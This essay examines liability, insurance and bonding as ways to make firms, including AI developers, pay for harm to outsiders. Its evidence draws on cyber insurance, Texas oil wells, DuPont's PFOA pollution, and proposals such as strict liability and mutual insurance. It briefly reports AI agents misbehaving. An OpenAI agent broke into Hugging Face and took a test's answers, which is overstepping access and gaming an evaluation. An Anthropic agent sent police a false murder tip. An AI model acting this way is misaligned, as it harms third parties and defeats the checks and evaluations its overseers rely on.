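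Lawyers often prevented insurers from learning from the breaches they paid for. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, the company's lawyers typically hired the technical investigators and directed their work to make the findings harder for opponents to obtain in a lawsuit. Many told the investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. This reduced the company's legal bill, but it left the insurer, and sometimes the company's own security staff, without a clear account of what had gone wrong.

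Schwarcz and Wolff apply the experience of computer security to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They doubt that insurers will know which AI safeguards work, since insurers struggled for more than two decades to learn which computer security measures work. They also expect firms threatened with lawsuits to spend money on reducing their legal exposure, which may not make anyone safer.

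Insurance could even reduce security. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017) model firms whose managers dislike risk and attackers who join in when attacks are profitable. Without insurance, a manager spends extra on security to avoid a ruinous loss. Insurance at a fair price removes that incentive, so the firm protects itself less. The easier targets attract more attackers, who then threaten every firm. A monopoly insurer might prefer this outcome because it can charge more when the threat is greater. This result comes from a model and depends on attackers responding quickly to changes in security, but it is a possible harm that the officials overlooked.

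Insurers' response when they started to lose money is the best reply to the sceptics. After a surge of ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021, they raised premiums sharply, and many refused to cover companies without tested backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The demand was sensible, since Cyentia found that attackers had used stolen or misused credentials in 43% to 60% of the incidents whose method it could identify. Insurers' records have also improved, and Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) used insurance claims going back to 2019. If this reply is right, insurers had seemed passive earlier because claims were still cheap.

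The reply shows that insurers can make firms buy particular safeguards, which is more than sceptics might have predicted. It does not show how many attacks those safeguards stopped. That would require comparing companies that an insurer forced to improve with similar companies that it did not. The reply also concerns ransomware, where the insured firm suffers most of the damage and claims the cost from its insurer. An insurer has no financial reason to demand safeguards for people who can never make a claim against its client.

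### Whether anyone has measured underinvestment

Researchers often treat underinvestment in security as an established fact when they have taken it from a model. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, study a Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security with stars. To explain why companies might need the scheme, they cite a version of the Gordon-Loeb model that includes losses to others but contains no data on what real firms spend.

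Low spending is not proof either. Abrardi and colleagues report that the median Italian company in a Bank of Italy survey spent €4,530 on cybersecurity, about 15% of a typical worker's annual gross pay. That might be plenty for a firm with two computers and no valuable data.

Romanosky raised the opposite possibility. If breaches cost firms no more than their other problems do, he said, "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". His figures can't show whether they are, partly because they exclude losses to outsiders and partly because they cover only the losses that remained after firms had paid for protection. A company with a $200,000 security budget and a one-in-ten chance each year of a $200,000 breach expects to lose $20,000 a year. Its budget could still be justified, because without it the company might have had such a breach every month. Whether it should spend more depends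 on how much loss the additional spending would prevent.

Estimates of the total harm are too rough to fill the gap. Abrardi and colleagues cite one estimate that cyber risk costs the world more than $200 billion a year and another that cybercrime cost more than $8 trillion in 2023. Governments often have no estimate at all. When a British member of parliament asked several departments about the economic cost of incidents linked to the Kremlin, ministers had no estimates, as Martin (2026) reported in *Russian cyberattacks against UK are 'Putin Tax' costing $3.3 billion, says lawmaker*.

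To measure underinvestment properly, researchers would need a case where some firms spent more on security for reasons unrelated to their own risk, such as a subsidy that reached one region a year before another. They would also need the cost of the extra safeguards, a record of incidents that included the ones firms would rather hide, and an estimate of what each incident cost people outside the firm. Suppose that 1,000 firms each spent an extra €10,000, or €10 million in all, and that this saved the firms €6 million and outsiders €9 million. Without the subsidy, the firms would have been financially right not to spend the money, because they would have lost €4 million, but society would have been €5 million worse off. If outsiders had saved only €3 million, the extra spending would have cost more than it saved everyone combined, and the firms would not have been underinvesting without it.

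Each of the available studies provides part of the evidence. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti measured a fall in harm to outsiders but not what firms paid to achieve it. Anderson compared spending and fraud but did not publish an estimate that others could test. The JLR figures cover the damage from one attack but not the cost of preventing it. Together, the studies support the view that firms and banks respond when a loss becomes their own, and Anderson's account suggests that they then choose different safeguards. Researchers still have to infer the size of the shortfall in spending from theory, even in cybersecurity, where they have thousands of recorded incidents.

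## What oil wells and chemical plants show about harm to outsiders

Studies of oil drilling and chemical manufacturing come closer than the cybersecurity evidence to showing how firms treat harm to strangers. Regulators in these industries count abandoned wells and pounds of toxic waste, so researchers can check whether the totals changed after a law or court ruling changed who had to pay. Files disclosed in lawsuits also show what one manufacturer's executives knew when they turned down a cheap safeguard.

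### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

A hypothetical company has $10 billion in assets, and its work carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion. It could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $200 million a year. This would prevent $500 million of expected loss a year, leaving society $300 million better off. The law makes the company liable for the whole disaster, but it can lose at most its $10 billion. Its own expected loss would therefore fall by only $50 million a year, so it declines to spend the $200 million.

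This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In the example, the safeguard pays for itself only if the firm has at least $40 billion to lose.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a safeguard that meets the courts' standard of care removes all of the firm's expected liability. In this example, that would save the company $100 million a year instead of $50 million. A firm with more than $20 billion would buy the safeguard, but one with $10 billion still would not.

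Low assets also affect which businesses exist. Without the safeguard, the company bears $100 million a year of expected disaster losses and outsiders bear $900 million, so the company would keep running a business that earned $150 million a year before those losses. But even with the safeguard, the business costs society $700 million a year in prevention and expected harm.

Compulsory insurance could correct both decisions. Suppose the law requires the company to insure against the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so the company spends $200 million on the safeguard to save $500 million. If the business earns less than the $700 million that the premium and safeguard cost together, it closes. Few companies would buy such a policy voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium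 would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

If the insurer can't see the safeguard, however, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured company gains nothing by spending the $200 million. Shavell proves that compulsory full insurance then leads firms to take no care at all, which is worse than leaving them with their own assets at risk. An insurer can verify, for example, that an electric utility has installed a safety device, but it may struggle to judge how well the utility trains its operators.

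Low assets can occasionally make a firm more careful, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). If a firm has $90 million and a 40% chance of causing $100 million of harm, an $11 million safeguard might lower that chance to 30%. A firm able to pay for all the harm would refuse the safeguard, because it would reduce expected damages by only $10 million. The firm with $90 million would buy it, because it expects to keep $55.3 million with the safeguard (70% of $79 million) and $54 million without it (60% of $90 million). If the accident happens, the firm loses everything either way, so the $11 million comes out of what the victims would have received.

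This effect matters only if ruin is fairly likely. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, it lowers the company's cost for the safeguard by only about $1 million. Shavell mentions the effect in a note and treats it as unimportant.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

An unplugged oil well can leak brine, methane and toxic chemicals into drinking water. If its owner has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an *orphan well*, and the state has to deal with it. In the online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does about $119,900 of damage, mostly by threatening groundwater. Plugging one cost Texas about $14,300.

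In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond, a guarantee that pays for clean-up if the operator does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers priced the bonds based on whether a driller could afford environmental costs and on its safety record. A small firm with a poor record therefore had to pay in advance for risks whose costs it could previously have avoided through bankruptcy.

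Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when it applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of similar firms that did not need one yet.

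The year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. The rate stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. The smaller firms that remained produced about 5% less oil and gas, and many transferred leases to other operators as their own renewal dates approached.

Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Per lease, orphan wells fell by 65% and violations of water protection rules by 25%. Well blowouts, in which oil, gas or brine escapes out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for industry-wide changes, the fall in blowouts was 51%. That is probably the safer figure, though the Louisiana data are thinner and the estimate is less precise.

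Better practices explain only part of the improvement. The bond also protected outsiders by changing which firms did the drilling. The drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better ones. Some production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its harm may have exceeded its value. Such rules can also shut out firms that would have done more good than harm, as Shavell warned in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). A plant that could cause $2 million of damage might have an expected loss of only $100,000, which its owner could afford without having $2 million.

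Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones in 2025, and the head of the state regulator said that new orphan wells were appearing faster than the state could plug them (The Texas Tribune, *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells*, 2025). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside for clean-up in the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas covers less than 2% of the projected $151.3 billion bill. A guarantee that covers a small part of the harm can evidently keep some careless firms out, but it gives the firms that stay much less reason to plug a well once the oil has run out.

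### Moving the danger into a smaller company

A large company can make itself judgment-proof for a particular risk by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually owes nothing. The American Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the average clean-up of a priority site costs $43 million. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent merely could control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

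The ruling reduced parent companies' liability in some parts of the country and left it unchanged in others, where courts had already used the narrower test. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

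These plants invested less in preventing pollution, but did not produce noticeably more or employ more people. Measures that changed the production process, such as modified equipment or better-controlled chemical reactions, fell by 15% to 17%, while changes to operating practices, such as improved record-keeping, did not. Weaker liability therefore affected some safeguards much more than others, as it did in Ross Anderson's comparison of American and European banks.

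The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's liability matters. Investors seem to have understood this too, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard arguments. The ruling raised pollution by 5% to 9% even though it removed only the claim on the parent and left the subsidiaries' own liability intact. Akey and Appel measured pounds of waste rather than illness, so their figures don't measure how much harm the extra pollution did.

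Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that companies also respond to the risk of very large claims by leaving hazardous stages of production to separate firms. When a chemical company buys a dangerous ingredient from a small supplier, the supplier's few assets limit what victims can recover. It is harder to prove that liability is the motive, because a small supplier may also be cheaper or more specialised.

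Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil wells with little remaining value are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. The new owners produce similar amounts from these wells but are less likely to plug them. By contrast, Texas's new bond rule in 2002 moved leases from small firms to large ones.

### What DuPont knew and what it could expect to pay

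A rich company can also avoid paying for harm if nobody finds out it was responsible. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this from the judgment-proof problem, though earlier writers often treated them as the same. DuPont, one of America's largest chemical companies, had the money to pay. From 1951 to 2013 it used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the surrounding air, ground and water.

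In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal DuPont documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew about the chemical PFOA. By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA did not break down and that it built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported defects in the eyes and nostrils of unborn rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the same kind. The company moved women out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water in the area, and tests found PFOA in it.

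That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to choose between stopping the use of PFOA, continuing with an incinerator to reduce the pollution, and continuing without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but decided to continue without the incinerator. The company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated the stakes in 1984 values:

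| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers 70,000 people and six diseases, and includes only medical costs and lost lives, not environmental damage. By this estimate, if the incinerator had stopped the pollution, each dollar spent on it would have prevented almost $20 of harm.

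DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 lawsuits. But at 1984 interest rates, a dollar due in 2017 was worth only about five cents in 1984. If the executives had been certain of paying the later penalties, spending $18.8 million on the incinerator to avoid a discounted $100 million would still have saved money. If the chance of getting caught was below 19%, the incinerator would have cost more than it saved. Shutting down the process would have lost money even if the penalties were certain, because the company would have given up $1.1 billion in profit to avoid the same $100 million.

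Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives could reasonably have put the chance below 19%, so that polluting was the choice that maximised the company's value even though it later got caught. They point to four pieces of bad luck for DuPont:

- The victims found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
- The company's own lawyers wrote frankly in emails because they did not yet realise that opponents could obtain them.
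- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on an unusually large health study, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. That understates the risk, because a leak, another lawyer or a different study might also have exposed DuPont. The events were not fully independent either, since an earlier settlement paid for the health study. The 19% threshold may also be too high. If the incinerator had run only until 2013, it would have cost about $15 million in 1984 values, and the threshold would have been about 15%.

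The documents do not show that anyone at DuPont made this calculation, and the security chiefs in the interview studies rarely calculated returns either. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, but it left out important evidence. The executives may have weighed the odds or believed what was convenient, but either way they chose what favoured the company's private return.

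DuPont's executives were much more careful with people inside the company. DuPont had set strict limits on employee exposure, and the executives heard at the meeting that exposure was within those limits. The memo has no equivalent discussion of a safe level for people outside the company who drank the water.

### Why lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together

Shapira and Zingales found that lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad name all failed in DuPont's case because each depended on information that the company controlled. People often expect one of these checks to work where another fails, but all three shared this weakness.

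People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The first important lawsuit came from a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, and the family did not know about PFOA when they complained. DuPont also made the evidence harder to find. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 the recipients of one memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

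The regulator also had little evidence to act on. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency could not demand tests of PFOA unless it had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturer. Companies often withheld it. When the agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. When DuPont found that PFOA levels near its plant exceeded its own guideline of one part per billion, it raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

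Personal ties weakened enforcement further. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm DuPont had hired to carry it out.

Reputation did not restrain DuPont, although the company was proud of its environmental record. By the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, scattered and hard to prove.

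Higher penalties would not necessarily have helped, because a company with more to lose from exposure has more reason to hide what it knows. Breach-notification laws addressed a similar problem by requiring firms to tell the victims. However, DuPont is one case, and outsiders know about it because the company got caught. The case shows how the three checks can fail together, but we can't infer from it how many chemical companies installed the incinerator or how many polluters have escaped notice.

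### How AI compares

The cases differ in four ways that affect how much of the harm a firm can expect to bear. AI needs two rows, because an ordinary error and a catastrophic attack have little in common:

| Case | Can anyone trace the harm? | How soon does it appear? | How large is it against the firm's assets? | Can regulators or insurers see how careful the firm is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil wells | Usually, through the licensed operator | Days for a blowout, years for a leak | Often more than a small operator can pay | Mostly, since an inspector can check whether a well is plugged |
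| Subsidiaries and small suppliers | Often to a site, though the firm may have closed | Often years or decades | Can exceed the small firm's assets | Partly, since American plants report emissions and abatement |
| DuPont and PFOA | Only after lawsuits and a large health study | Decades | Within DuPont's means | Hardly, since DuPont held the evidence |
| Everyday AI errors | Often, if someone kept records | Usually days or months | Usually small | Partly, by testing the product |
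| Catastrophic attack with an AI model's help | Perhaps never | Soon after the attack | Could exceed any company's assets | Partly, since a filter is easier to check than the quality of a safety test |

After a catastrophic attack, an AI developer could be unable to pay for all the harm, like the small driller, and also have a chance of escaping blame, like DuPont. The two effects multiply. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, the safeguard saved the company $50 million a year. If investigators could trace only one attack in ten to the model used, that saving would fall to $5 million, while the safeguard would still cost $200 million and prevent $500 million of harm. The effects combine only when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, so whether the largest AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster.

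Delay should matter less for AI than it did for DuPont. At the interest rate Shapira and Zingales used, a penalty due in two years keeps 83% of its value, compared with about 5% after 33 years. The managers responsible would probably still be in their jobs when a cyberattack became public, so their reputations would be at stake too. Some harms from AI could build up slowly, such as the effects of years of poor advice from a chatbot, and PFOA is the closer comparison for these.

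AI developers also hold much of the evidence about their own products, as DuPont did. They run many of the tests for dangerous capabilities and keep the records of what users asked. A regulator that relies on developers to report problems needs them to notice the problems and report them honestly. Anthropic's filters failed to run on some platforms for eleven months, and an inspector who asked only whether the company had filters would not have discovered the failure.

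A bond requirement like the one in Texas would probably drive out small AI companies first. In Texas, the loss of small drillers helped outsiders because the larger drillers had better records. But the largest AI developers train the most capable models, so moving work to them might reduce everyday errors without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. These developers could also leave risky uses to small deployers, much as a chemical company can leave a hazardous step to a supplier.

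Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that strike people other than the firm's customers. But he argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. An insurer could inspect a plugged well in an afternoon, but to base a premium on the quality of a filter against biological weapons, it would need to attack the filter repeatedly and retest it whenever the developer changed the model. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium instead, a fully insured company would save money by no longer maintaining its filter.

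## Proposals to make AI companies pay for outside harm

Several proposals would make AI developers bear losses that now fall on other people. This section compares them using the earlier example of a company with $10 billion in assets that would not pay $200 million a year to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50 million.

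| Proposal | What the developer would pay | When | What someone must prove or estimate | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Damages, up to everything it owns | After the harm | That its system caused the harm | Untraceable harm, and damages above its assets |
| Punitive damages for uncompensated risk | An extra sum on top of the damages for a smaller accident | After the smaller accident | The cause, and the odds that the accident could have been a catastrophe | Catastrophes that come without warning |
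| Shared residual liability | Part of the damages that a ruined rival cannot pay | After the rival's catastrophe | That the rival was liable, and how risky each firm is | Harm beyond the whole industry's means |
| Compulsory insurance | A yearly premium | Before any harm | The insurer's estimate of the risk | Harm above the policy's limit or outside its terms |
| Tax on risk | A charge equal to the expected external loss | Before any harm | The government's estimate of the risk | Risks that nobody can estimate |

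### Strict liability

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability with the law on dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026), reprinted from The Conversation, describes the main attraction of strict liability as shifting risk from society to companies that hope for vast revenues.

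American courts might not need a new law to make AI companies pay for outside harm. They already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous even when people take care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because no developer can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. He wrote the paper after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a test.

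In a negligence case, a court is supposed to ask whether another precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Trout points out that in practice courts mostly compare a firm with the rest of its industry. Suppose no developer uses a safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A developer sued for negligence could reply that it did what everyone else did. Under strict liability, it could expect to owe $20 million in damages without the safeguard, so it would have a reason to buy it. It would also owe damages for accidents that no precaution could prevent, which gives it a reason to release a risky product less widely.

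Strict liability would not change the incentive of the company in the example, which would already owe the full $100 billion and could not pay it. A negligence rule would give the company a somewhat stronger incentive to buy the safeguard, but not enough to make it do so.

Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to find out whose system hurt them. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that the company told the authorities months later. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately, which should help some victims work out whom to sue.

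### Liability and the decision to release a model

How much of the harm a developer should bear also depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a developer that can release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. With no competitors, its interests match society's when:

harm it does not pay for / harm it pays for = customers' benefit / developer's profit

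Customers' benefit is what the system is worth to them beyond its price. If customers gain $8 billion and the developer earns $2 billion, the ratio of their gain to its earnings is 4, so the developer should pay for a fifth of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some systems that would do more good than harm.

This rule applies to the decision to release, but not to the choice of safeguards. A filter against weapons requests barely affects ordinary customers, so a developer will spend the right amount on filtering only if it bears the whole loss. No single share of the damages will therefore lead a developer to make the right decision on both release and safeguards.

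In Choi and colleagues' model, competition may lead two developers to release too early because each wants the advantage of being first, even if liability is set at the level that would be right for them jointly. If testing reveals little, they may instead wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

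### The objections of October 2026

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Strict liability is a concern for open models because it would charge developers for uses they could neither prevent nor profit from. These developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and alter the model. They cannot block a dangerous request on someone else's computer or recall a copy, and they may earn nothing from most users. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, a developer that keeps 1% of the benefit should bear only 1% of the harm when it decides whether to release.

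People harmed by an open model suffer just as much as people harmed by a paid one. If users can remove any safeguard a developer adds, the main precaution the developer controls is whether to publish, and strict liability would make it consider the harm before publishing. The law would have less effect on foreign developers that American courts cannot reach, and people could still download their models.

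One objection is that liability could push AI developers into their customers' businesses, where they would control the finished product. A developer that must pay for the mistakes of a law firm's chatbot might prefer to sell legal advice itself, since it could then supervise the chatbot and keep the profit. Contracts could reduce this pressure. In Tsoy's model of AI supply chains, moving existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fee between them.

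American politicians have proposed both reducing and increasing liability for harm from AI. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers who publish technical details from some civil suits over professionals' use of their products. In 2026 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

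Some AI executives also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Senator Josh Hawley replied in September 2026 that Congress should make them liable instead. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley about liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The example of the $10 billion company supports his objection, because that company skips a worthwhile safeguard even when it is fully liable.

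### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited accident that could have been far worse. These damages would reflect the harm that the developer risked but could never have compensated, so the developer would pay for catastrophic risk while it still could.

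Suppose the fault that could cause the $100 billion disaster also causes an average of one small accident a year, with $1 million of damage. The part of the disaster's expected harm that the company could not pay for is $900 million a year. A court that followed Weil would add about $900 million to the damages for each small accident. If the safeguard also halved the number of small accidents, it would save the company about $500 million a year in all, and the company would buy it.

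The court would need evidence about the probability of something that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that it would rarely accept punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages. The award in the example is 900 times the ordinary damages. If the court could add only $9 million, the safeguard would save the company about $55 million a year, and the company would again decline to adopt it.

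Some disasters may also come without warning. If the first serious misuse of a model's biological knowledge causes a pandemic, the developer will not have had to pay for that risk in an earlier lawsuit.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman cites as precedents the state funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails and the formulas that set banks' deposit insurance charges.

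If the company in the example had four equally risky rivals, each would owe $22.5 billion after the disaster. The safeguard would still save the company only $50 million a year, but it would save each rival about $113 million. No rival would pay the full $200 million for it, but any two could split the cost and both gain. The rivals could also refuse to do business with the company until it installed the safeguard, or give it their own safety software. Friedman hopes for this kind of pressure and cooperation, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow it.

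Rivals can exert this pressure only if they can see how careful the company is, and each would rather leave the expense to the others. The formula might also fail to reward care, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a developer's scale more than its care. A developer that installed an excellent filter would owe the same share of a rival's damages as before.

Friedman also considers moral hazard. The simplest protection is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others pay. But he worries that the firm's collapse could interrupt important safety work or hand its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. The law could instead set a fixed sum above which the others contribute, perhaps through loans to the firm. However, any arrangement that lets the firm keep some of its assets leaves it with less to lose.

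The scheme works only if someone first wins a case against the responsible developer. If courts seldom find developers liable, their rivals face little risk under it.

### What insurers cover now

Existing insurance probably covers most small losses from AI, according to Trout. A technology company's errors-and-omissions policy might pay if a client sued over a bug an AI agent wrote. A general liability policy might pay if a product containing AI injured someone. Few policies mention AI, so insurers can dispute claims, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. By late 2025, more insurers were excluding AI from their policies as losses grew, and Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

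Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payment for any single error. With a limit of $5 million per claim, an insurer pays at most $5 million for one data breach, even if its victims file 50 lawsuits.

### Could the developers pay $20 billion?

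Trout first looked for reasons AI developers might take too little care, because insurance can correct that problem only where it exists. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

He tested whether developers were judgment-proof by comparing their finances in mid-2025 with a $20 billion liability, his estimate of the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Smaller firms such as Mistral, with about $30 million in annual revenue, probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic probably lacked the cash but might have raised it if their investors stayed calm. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which should make raising money easier.

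The $20 billion is what insurers could pay, but a disaster might cost more. Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman uses as a comparison, did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Trout's finding therefore doesn't show that even the largest developers could pay for a catastrophe.

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause was not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition about two people. His stronger argument is that a start-up losing money may worry more about falling behind this year than about a rare disaster later. He also gives more weight to founders' overconfidence, the industry's shared reputation and the spillovers from safety research than to inability to pay. An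 insurance premium would at least make the company pay for part of the distant loss this year.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout wants a law that would require a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, for at least about $2 billion each. The policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. He expects less from a broad law that required, say, $100 million of cover from every AI business, because insurers would spread their attention over many clients and small accidents, and wait for claims instead of studying catastrophes.

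Ordinary insurers might not sell such large policies. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million.

He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would charge more. He points to American Nuclear Insurers, a single specialised insurer that employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the inspections. A sole insurer also keeps the benefit of its safety research, because no competitor can attract its safer clients by charging less.

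The premium on a $2 billion policy would give the company in the example little extra reason to adopt the $200 million safeguard. If the premium tracked the risk exactly, the safeguard would lower it by $10 million a year. Adding the $50 million the company would save on its own assets brings the total to $60 million, far less than the safeguard costs. Even with $20 billion of cover, the total would be only $150 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard either. The mandate would have to help in other ways, such as sharing the cost of research, making managers plan for rare events, or requiring much cheaper precautions.

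The risk would also be hard to price, as the record of cyber insurance suggests. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse cover to a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, even if it cannot calculate how much the safeguard is worth. It can also charge larger developers more, which might limit how widely they release risky systems but might not make each system safer.

A mutual has a conflict of interest because the developers it insures also own it, and if they all dislike an expensive test, they could agree not to require it. Under a negligence rule, they might even save money by keeping the industry's usual standard low. Trout prefers strict liability partly because the mutual would then pay for the harm whatever the usual standard was. He would also require the mutual to have a high financial rating, to stop developers from pressing it to charge too little.

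In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pool safety research. They argue that developers learn too little from lawsuits, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation. A mutual would have its members' money at stake and could investigate incidents itself, but its members would decide how much of its findings to publish.

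### A tax on risk

A Pigouvian tax does not depend on a disaster happening, so it could make a company pay even if a disaster would bankrupt it or nobody could connect the company with the harm.

To set such a tax, a government chooses something it can measure and sets the charge per unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider taxes on electricity, computing power, profits and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. These are easier to measure than risk, but taxing them may not reward the right precautions.

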